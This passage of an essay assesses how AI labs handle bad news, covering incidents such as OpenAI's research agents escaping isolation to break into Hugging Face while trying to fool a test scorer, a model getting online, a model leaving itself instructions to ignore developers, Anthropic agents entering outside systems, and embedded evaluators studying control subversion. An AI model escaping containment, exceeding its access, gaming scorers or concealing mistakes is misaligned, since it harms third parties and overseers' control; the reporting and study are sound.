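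| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed it; OpenAI then traced it to its own agents | Local fix, then global fix and part of an inquiry | New isolation, monitoring and rules for pausing |
| OpenAI: model gets online, September 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring | Global fix | Frontier training offline, faster shutdown |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra fails tests, September 2026 | OpenAI's own tests | Local fix | – |
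| Anthropic: agents enter three organisations' systems, 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it | At least a local fix | Steps to pause training during the investigation |
| Anthropic: Cathedral enters its systems, October 2026 | Cathedral reported it | Public relations, with an admission | – |

Half the rows are about OpenAI, partly because it has published long accounts of its failures, so the table is not a sound basis for ranking the labs.

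### Two explanations for an over-flattering ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Within days users were posting conversations in which it praised terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The next day the company said it had focused too much on short-term user feedback, but it did not explain how the model had got through testing.

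OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, but none of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, a decision the company now described as "the wrong call".

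The testers were messengers in Westrum's sense. People heard them, and there is no sign that anyone punished them, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers than to their impressions. Users' complaints had forced the company to explain itself, but it could easily have left out the testers' concerns, since few if any outsiders knew about them. It disclosed them anyway. It also changed its procedure for later launches so that a problem with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the numbers looked good. The "inquiry" code is based on that admission and that change. Outsiders could check part of the follow-through in August, when OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 included measurements of flattery.

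### Grok's unauthorised change and its code update

xAI's explanations in 2025 run through much of the failure row of Westrum's table. In February users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He did not name the person, but this is about as close to scapegoating as a lab has come in public.

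In May Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation, evading its review process and violating its policies. This response is what Westrum meant by justice, because it identifies a rule and a breach of it. The explanation may well be true, but a generative organisation would also ask why one person could change a public chatbot's instructions alone. xAI went some way towards addressing this by promising to publish Grok's instructions, stop staff from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

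Two months later Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. Musk first said Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July xAI apologised and blamed a code update, which for 16 hours had led the bot to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI quoted the instructions it held responsible, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. This explanation was much more informative than the one in May, but xAI did not say who had wanted such an instruction or why nobody had tested its effect.

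The July failure also tests the May fix. The faulty update ran for sixteen hours, so the round-the-clock monitoring was either not yet working or too slow. Publishing the instructions did help, because outsiders could see that xAI had just told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and that it deleted the line afterwards. The May response therefore deserves the rating "partial global fix", although a generous reader might have rated it a "global fix" on the day it was announced.

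### What OpenAI's staff had seen before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran tens of thousands of agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, and meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. Some escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff worked out what had happened. They told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had gone a week without knowing what its agents had done.

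Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which the company published on 26 August, gives these dates:

- **26 May.** Around this date an internal team noticed an agent using a shared internal system as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test in which agents were using such a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
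- **5 July.** The shared system had failed under the agents' activity. Responders found that agents had gained control of it, took it offline and began closing the weakness.
- **7 July.** The tests resumed.

According to the same report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents either did not know about the message board at the time of the July repair or did not see why it mattered. At least two groups of staff had seen something these leaders needed to know, but it had still not reached them more than a week after the second group saw it. This is some of the best public evidence from any lab on how bad news travels among engineers, rather than among executives and directors.

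There is no sign that anyone suppressed the news or punished the people who had it. OpenAI's explanation is that the behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it took expertise from several teams. Westrum's bureaucratic type has this weakness, because people there send information through standard channels, and this information had none. On 5 and 6 July staff made a local fix, closing the route the agents had used, but the agents found another within days.

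OpenAI's changes after the attack went much further. The company is writing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate and who may order a pause. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should now pause the activity, which reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' actions and written reasoning. It calculated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

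That is a global fix but only part of an inquiry, because OpenAI wrote mainly about technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs. It did not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or what happened to the observation in May. Forlini noticed that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

### What METR and Redwood could investigate

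OpenAI also let three outsiders work unpaid at its offices for six days. Two were employees of METR and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

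Wijk and colleagues also corrected the accepted explanation of why the agents did it. OpenAI's report, published the same day, described the agents as looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their text, and used it on a passage about how it had trained and used the main model. But it let stand a conclusion that contradicted its own, and a company mainly concerned with its image would have been tempted to get the wording changed.

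The terms were otherwise restrictive. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, which left out the warning signs in training in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the material the investigators examined dated from 7 July onwards. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI had added one of their seven questions, the one on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. They found that it had, since perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. The inquiry covered the agents thoroughly but barely examined the people, so the public depends on OpenAI's word for what staff knew in May and June.

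Access did improve as the work went on. OpenAI had planned to give the investigators two days, but it invited them back twice when they found the data inadequate, and it supplied about 1,300 transcripts in all. Nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth, and Wijk and colleagues called many of the researchers forthcoming. In October, OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had worked on its own investigation. The dismissal is disputed, and staff may be less forthcoming next time because of it.

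### Pauses, and a model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. Any lab can make promises, but one that only wanted to look careful would not choose to use that much extra computing. The pause was narrow, though. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable model at the time.

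On 20 September another research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models and resumed on 1 October.

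In Westrum's terms, this is a different kind of failure from July's. The information reached someone almost at once, but the system for acting on it did not work, or perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert wrongly believed the shutdown had happened. Either way, the August repairs were not enough.

In November OpenAI set out a broader response in *Managing frontier AI risk*, under which OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access. Staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop failed in September, so the value of this response depends heavily on whether it works now, which outsiders cannot easily test.

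Eight days after the September escape, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This was a local fix, since OpenAI only held back the faulty model, but it may be the most favourable episode for OpenAI in the table. Testers found a problem, the news reached people who could stop the launch, and they stopped it at a commercial cost. In April 2025, testers' unease about GPT-4o had not been enough to stop a release. The comparison is not quite fair, because by September 2026 the testers had measurements and the industry was watching.

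### Anthropic's agents and Cathedral's

According to TechSpot, Anthropic has also admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of three organisations. Its public statements changed tone over a few weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. By 9 September, Nolan was reporting that Anthropic too had taken steps to pause training while it investigated unauthorised actions by its models.

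The August statement was public relations, although it may have referred only to training, where the safeguards could have been better than in tests. The pause is the more important response because it involved a sacrifice. Whether the case counts as "inquiry" depends on how Anthropic learned of the break-ins. If its staff found them by going back through old tests, they were looking for bad news, but if one of the three organisations complained, Anthropic had little choice but to respond.

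In October, eSecurity Planet reported that Cathedral, a security start-up, had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report security faults and stay within set limits. Cathedral said it had followed the standards for such research.

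When an outsider breaks in to prove a point, as when an employee leaks, it is hard to tell whether the company objects to the message or only to the method. Anthropic could reasonably want to stop strangers from reading its staff's salaries, and it did confirm the embarrassing core of the story. But attacking both the messenger's conduct and accuracy is a common way to play down bad news, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It would help the coding to know whether Cathedral had told Anthropic privately before going public, which rule Cathedral broke, and whether Anthropic's other suppliers had the same weakness. If Anthropic checked all its suppliers for the weakness, it made a global fix even though it sounded defensive.

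### Habit or pressure

Every response in the table was addressed to an audience. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack only one day after finding the evidence, but Hugging Face's own investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so denial would probably have failed within weeks. A Senate investigation was under way by late September, and California sued in November. The law also adds some pressure. In May OpenAI (2026) had published a framework linking its safety practices to new rules in California and the European Union. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, though its definition of such incidents is narrow and the state does not have to publish the reports.

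Disclosure is stronger evidence of a generative culture when the lab could have kept the incident secret, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that, once a victim has gone public, 90% of generative labs and 60% of pathological ones would publish a detailed report. Publication then favours "generative" over "pathological" by only 1.5 to 1. If 30% of generative labs and 1% of pathological ones would disclose a near miss that nobody outside the lab knows about, disclosure favours "generative" by 30 to 1.

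OpenAI has disclosed some near misses or similar incidents. In July 2026 it wrote that its tests had failed to catch unwanted behaviour that a model later showed during limited internal use. The same model had earlier disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the post, saw it as confirmation of what AI safety researchers had long predicted. On 16 September OpenAI published six more incidents and a procedure for reporting others. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a case, and staff whom the reviewers overrule may go to senior leaders. The article also says that OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12.

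Outside pressure also contributed. OpenAI promised the procedure after new reports of its agents misbehaving on the public internet, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. In some of the six incidents, agents had put files on public websites, where a stranger might have found them. In others, a model left itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages or tried to conceal mistakes during training. Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen these, so they count most as evidence of its information culture.

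The earliest incidents dated from October 2025, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. Both can be right if staff found the older cases only when they searched past records, as they did on a large scale after July. It is also unclear when OpenAI learned of an incident in Australia, where an agent got round restrictions on a government health statistics site in June and the authorities heard of it only in September. The delay was neglect if OpenAI knew in June, but if it found out only in September, the authorities heard fairly promptly.

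The deadlines give outsiders a rare way to measure whether prompt disclosure is a habit. OpenAI published its account of the 20 September escape by the 27th, meeting the six-business-day deadline while the story was embarrassing and a shutdown had failed. If it still meets the deadlines in a year when no newspaper is asking, that will be better evidence of its culture than any report from the summer of 2026.

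A company that is forced to publish a report can still volunteer details. OpenAI disclosed that its on-call staff had advised letting the June test run, which Hugging Face could not have known, just as it had told users about the testers who disliked GPT-4o. OpenAI's lawyers may have expected the June advice to come out in court eventually, which weakens the inference that the disclosure was voluntary. But lawyers more often recommend silence, and California's lawsuit now accuses the company of disregarding red flags, an accusation that details in its own report could clearly be used to support.

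Labs don't disclose every failure. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR asked the companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst. Until they do, a lab with no entry in a table like this one may have had no failures, or it may have missed or not disclosed the ones it had.

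### Does early release make failure normal?

Critics have a more basic objection, which David Robinson made about OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic. They say that if a company releases a product, waits for trouble and then fixes it, the company will come to see trouble as routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance and described how it happened at NASA before the Challenger disaster of 1986. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights, but because the shuttles returned safely, engineers and managers gradually accepted damage that the design did not allow for.

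The advice of 27 June looks uncomfortably similar. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem in all current frontier models, and its staff work constantly to patch it. People who see agents cheat every week may not be alarmed when agents start doing it together.

OpenAI defends iterative deployment as a way for developers to learn and for society to adapt. The GPT-4o update supports the first part fairly well. It passed every automated test, and the full extent of the problem became clear only once very many people were using it. No lab could have tried all those conversations beforehand. OpenAI also wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and it has never claimed that it should simply wait for harm.

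OpenAI could add that its reactions grew more cautious over 2026, whereas normalisation would have made them more relaxed. In June it let a suspicious test continue. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and shelved another model that was nearly ready. This is a fair answer to the charge that its staff had become used to failure, at least for the period after July, but it responds less well to Robinson's complaint that the failures keep growing, because each new precaution followed an incident that earlier precautions had not prevented.

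Neither side's argument fits the Hugging Face attack well. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no deployment to learn from and no gradual introduction for society to adapt to. When a model can cause harm during testing, developers need to be cautious before release. OpenAI seems to have accepted this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused in August. It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration.

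## Assessments by outside bodies, from documents and with inside access

AI labs seldom face outside inspectors who can read their records and question their staff, as aviation inspectors can at an airline. Most bodies that assess the labs work from published documents and whatever the labs choose to add. In the second half of 2026, a few assessors also got desks inside OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these bodies uses Westrum's typology, but some examine how labs treat staff who raise concerns, which is the closest any outsider has come to placing the labs in it.

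### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The broadest assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The Institute publishes the index about twice a year. For this edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai returned. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew, and the Institute averaged their grades.

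The domain closest to information culture is Governance and Accountability. One of its four indicators covers a company's legal structure and mandate. The other three cover whistleblowing:

- how much of the company's whistleblowing policy outsiders can read
- how well the policy meets international standards, on 29 items scored from 0 to 10
- "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", which is about whether staff can in practice raise safety concerns without fear and expect someone to deal with them

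| Company | What outsiders can read | Policy quality, out of 10 | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | The full policy | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 | C− |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics | 0.5 | D− |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | F |
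| Mistral | No policy | 0.5 | F |
| DeepSeek | No policy | 0.0 | F |
| Z.ai | No policy | 0.0 | F |

The Institute let each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator, so nobody outside the panel can work out how much any one indicator contributed to a grade. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may have contributed a good deal to Anthropic's B. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and gradually gains the power to choose most of its directors. This is a real check on the company's leaders, but it has little to do with how a manager treats an engineer who reports a failed test.

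Google's 5.6 for policy quality also needs to be read with care, because its policy is not public and the score depends on what Google told the Institute about it. In the 2026 survey, Google DeepMind answered that nothing had changed since the year before and skipped the remaining whistleblowing questions. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful.

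### The record behind the grades

For the indicator on reporting culture, the Institute's staff looked for documented whistleblowing cases, restrictive contracts, signals from leaders, outside evidence that staff feel safe, leaks, and departures over safety. They listed this evidence for each company:

- **Anthropic** gave up nondisparagement clauses in 2024 and later endorsed a Californian law that protects whistleblowers. The staff found no public case of retaliation.
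- **OpenAI** had its exit contracts, the resignations and the open letter of 2024, and then the dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister.
- **Google DeepMind** faces a claim from an engineer who says Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes. Two people from Google's sales and cloud businesses also said the company had retaliated after they reported a manager's misconduct. A judge dismissed one of those claims.
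- **Meta** had confidentiality and nondisparagement clauses that the US labour board ruled illegal, and it has enforced such a clause against a former policy director.
- **xAI** suffered a leak about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train Grok. Some of them worried about how the company might use the recordings.
- **Alibaba** dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. She had first complained internally, and the company had ignored her.

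For DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai they found nothing. The reviewers disagreed about what to make of that.

These cases are some evidence of how the parent companies treat complainants in general, but none involves a person who reported that a model had failed a safety test. Most concern personal misconduct, politics or contracts, and two of the three recent Google cases come from outside Google DeepMind.

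Company size distorts the comparison too. Suppose that one employee in 100,000 makes a public claim of retaliation each year (an invented rate). Google, with more than 180,000 employees, would have nearly two claims a year. A lab with 5,000 employees would have a 90% chance of having none in two years. If its managers retaliated five times as often, it would still have a 61% chance. At that size, the better-behaved lab is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to have a clean record.

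The Institute's notes on best practice treat a low number of leaks as a good sign, because it suggests that the company deals with problems internally. Frightened staff also leak little, so this rule could give a pathological lab a better assessment than it deserves.

Several reviewers thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and, above all, Meta did not match their policies. The Institute concedes that it may undervalue safety culture by focusing on practices it can document. Its evidence also ends before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 and the public dissent of Anthropic's senior researchers, so the C and B grades describe the labs as they looked in early June.

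### A high score for xAI's wording

When an assessment is based on documents, a company can score well through its written promises alone. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' documents on how they will manage catastrophic risks. One of the 65 criteria was "speak-up culture". Anthropic got 90% for promising anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contracts that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. xAI got 75% for promising whistleblower protection, including for staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but did not promise not to retaliate.

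Stelling and colleagues scored xAI three times as high as OpenAI for speak-up culture, but seven months later the Institute scored OpenAI's whistleblowing policy more than five times as high as xAI's. The results differ partly because the two teams read different documents. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so they didn't count OpenAI's promise not to retaliate, which was in a separate policy. The Institute looked for details from xAI, such as who investigates a report and how soon the person who made it hears back, and found few.

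Neither score measures how xAI's managers respond when someone raises a concern. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a company may do more or less than it writes. They cite xAI as a company that did less, because it released its model Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. They also found that xAI had weakened its framework between February and August 2025, replacing "would" with "may" in several places. An engineer has since sued xAI, claiming that it fired him for raising safety concerns, a dispute nobody could have predicted from a score of 75%. A court has not yet ruled on his claim.

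A written promise is weak evidence because it is so easy to make. If 90% of generative labs and 80% of pathological ones would promise not to retaliate, the promise favours "generative" by 1.1 to 1. Its absence would favour "pathological" by 2 to 1, but only if the reader has checked every document where it might be. A reader who had checked only OpenAI's framework would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had made no such promise.

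Scorers can also have ties to the companies they score. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. G42 was the only company to match Anthropic's 90%. The researchers disclosed the connection and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the framework's text supports each one.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's whistleblowing policies

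The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, has examined the whistleblowing policies of OpenAI and Anthropic more closely. OpenAI was the first frontier lab to publish its policy, in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit contracts. AIWI and specialists in whistleblowing law found seven main weaknesses in the three-page document. The most serious was probably the large role of OpenAI's legal team, whose duty is to protect the company. By James Reason's standard, those who collect reports should be separate from those with the power to punish, so company lawyers are an awkward choice.

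In January 2026 OpenAI replaced the document with a 13-page policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The policy gives the compliance team the central role and makes AI safety a separate category, with examples such as gaps in testing. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and send an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, someone checks on the person 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

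AIWI still found nothing on how an employee could appeal against the outcome, how independent the compliance team is, or whether anyone measures how well the system works. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the criticism arrived, so outsiders cannot tell how much the criticism changed. But OpenAI discussed the findings with its critics and produced a more specific policy, which is more than most of the British hospitals in Gillespie and Reader's study did.

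Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, and AIWI welcomed it with reservations in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Other misconduct falls under a broader policy that remains internal. Employees can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and reports about the officer go to the company's president. So the person who oversees the framework also receives complaints that the company is breaking it. Kaplan knows the subject well, but a junior employee may hesitate to complain to a founder about his own project.

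AIWI called Anthropic the first lab to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. This is a little generous, because a Californian law was about to require internal reporting channels, though apparently not the publication of whistleblowing policies. AIWI also credited Anthropic with being the first lab to commit publicly to monitoring how its whistleblowing system works. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave Anthropic no credit for measuring effectiveness, presumably because the policy doesn't specify any metrics.

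The two organisations also disagree about OpenAI. AIWI found no separate process in the 2026 policy for misconduct by senior leaders, but the Institute gave the same policy full marks for having a separate channel for such reports. OpenAI had told the Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, which may explain the difference. The disagreement is still surprising, because AIWI had supported the Institute's research on policies. If specialists can read one document so differently, the gap between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4 is too small to show a real difference.

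The Institute gave OpenAI's policy zero for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, and gave Anthropic and Google full marks. This score is more informative than OpenAI's average. Nine months after adopting the policy, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni following their dealings with outsiders. The zero suggests that staff in their position had no written promise of protection to rely on, though it does not show whether the two broke a clear rule.

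### What Californian law requires, and what labs keep private

California's SB 53 sets minimum standards for labs. A lab may not retaliate against covered employees who tell the authorities that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. These employees must have an anonymous internal channel, and the lab must tell anyone who uses it, every month, how the investigation is going and what the company has done. AIWI lists three further duties:

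- to report whistleblowing activity to officers and directors every quarter
- to remind employees of their rights every year
- to have a separate process for complaints about senior leaders

In January 2026 AIWI found no explicit commitment in OpenAI's policy to any of these three duties or to the monthly updates. OpenAI may carry them all out without having written them down. AIWI commended OpenAI for apparently letting all its employees use the anonymous channel for these concerns, although the law covers only those responsible for critical safety risks.

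Even a channel that meets the law can be dangerous to use. AIWI cites figures from the SEC, the US securities regulator, that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented cases of retaliation. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of people who did not, but the true ratio could be quite different. Part of any gap is also inevitable, because a company cannot punish someone it has not identified. Given these figures, AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer before they use any lab's channel.

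AIWI wants labs to publish statistics as well as policies: how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often retaliation follows, and how satisfied the whistleblowers are. According to the Future of Life Institute, many large companies, including Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, already publish such statistics every year. None of the nine AI companies got any points for measuring how well its system works. Under SB 53, officers and directors should be seeing some of these figures every quarter, but the figures stay inside the company.

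Readers could use such figures to tell a bureaucratic lab from a generative one, which they cannot do from policies. Two labs with identical policies might each receive 200 reports in a year, and one might change something after 80 of them and the other after two. If neither punished anyone, the Institute's list of cases would show nothing against either lab, even though the second neglects its messengers. A lab could inflate its figure by counting trivial changes, so it would need to give examples of what it changed.

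Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. According to AIWI, the company informally gave METR some information on how much its staff use its channel.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes long reports arguing that the risks from its models are acceptable, and it has shown METR unpublished material so that METR can review the arguments. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

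On 20 October 2026 METR published a second critical review, "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report". Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

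The last finding counts against Anthropic because the public evidence gave readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring, although Anthropic may have had security reasons for withholding the examples. In its favour, Anthropic showed the examples to a reviewer who was free to say publicly that they looked bad. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so such a statement could have cost it money.

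Westrum's typology concerns how information flows, so it matters who inside Anthropic had already noticed the weak monitoring. If engineers had reported it and managers were fixing it, information was flowing well. If engineers knew and managers did not, Anthropic had the same problem that OpenAI had with the agents' message board in June 2026. METR was assessing an argument about risk, and its published conclusions do not settle this question.

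Anthropic gave METR more access after METR had publicly called a central argument of the company's risk report inadequate. This resembles how generative organisations treat messengers. It is weaker evidence than if Anthropic had treated an employee this way, because METR is well known and outside the company, and dropping it after a bad review would have caused a scandal.

### Evaluators with desks inside the labs

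Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October a new arrangement under which six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access much like an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports, as Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still make them remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised. The right to publish is new, since Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 safety frameworks they read promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

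OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Three of the arrangements show how much the terms differ:

| Assessor | Time and people | Subject | Published reports |
|---|---|---|---|
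| METR at Anthropic | Six people | The risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | OpenAI can redact and request delays; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Part of its team for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI can redact and request delays |

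On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would give outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting an accord the labs had signed at the White House, without mentioning Altman's pledge. But he also praised the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this.

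None of the arrangements names information culture as a subject. In September Apollo had argued, in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. One of its examples was how the company responds to concerning behaviour, which is very close to Westrum's subject. But the four areas listed in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) are all about the models:

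- whether training rewards them for subverting controls
- whether tests can bring such subversion out
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower subject still, the company's tests of how well its models behave after training.

The scope is wider at Anthropic, which says it wants independent assessment of both its models and its safety practices, and hopes to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. "Safety practices" could reasonably include what happens to an engineer's warning, but METR would have to decide whether to examine that.

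Assessors will learn something about a lab's culture even if their terms of reference don't include it. In Amy Edmondson's hospital study, a researcher ranked the units by openness based only on time spent in them, and his ranking closely matched their error rates. Six people who spend months in a lab's offices could form a similar judgement, especially if they work with several teams. OpenAI's protocols also provide for discussions with employees.

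It is less certain that assessors could publish such a judgement. Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors or because, like details of computing power and training, it is commercially sensitive. An observation that managers ignore warnings would not obviously fit either reason. OpenAI has the right to redact confidential information. If it defines this as broadly as it did in its 2024 exit papers, which treated the company's practices and staffing as proprietary, it could remove most of what an assessor might write about its culture. Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work would then be valuable, because readers would at least learn that something was missing.

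Staff also have to be willing to talk to assessors. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. Whatever the company's actual reason was, researchers there who remember his dismissal may keep their conversations with an assessor short.

### Staff surveys

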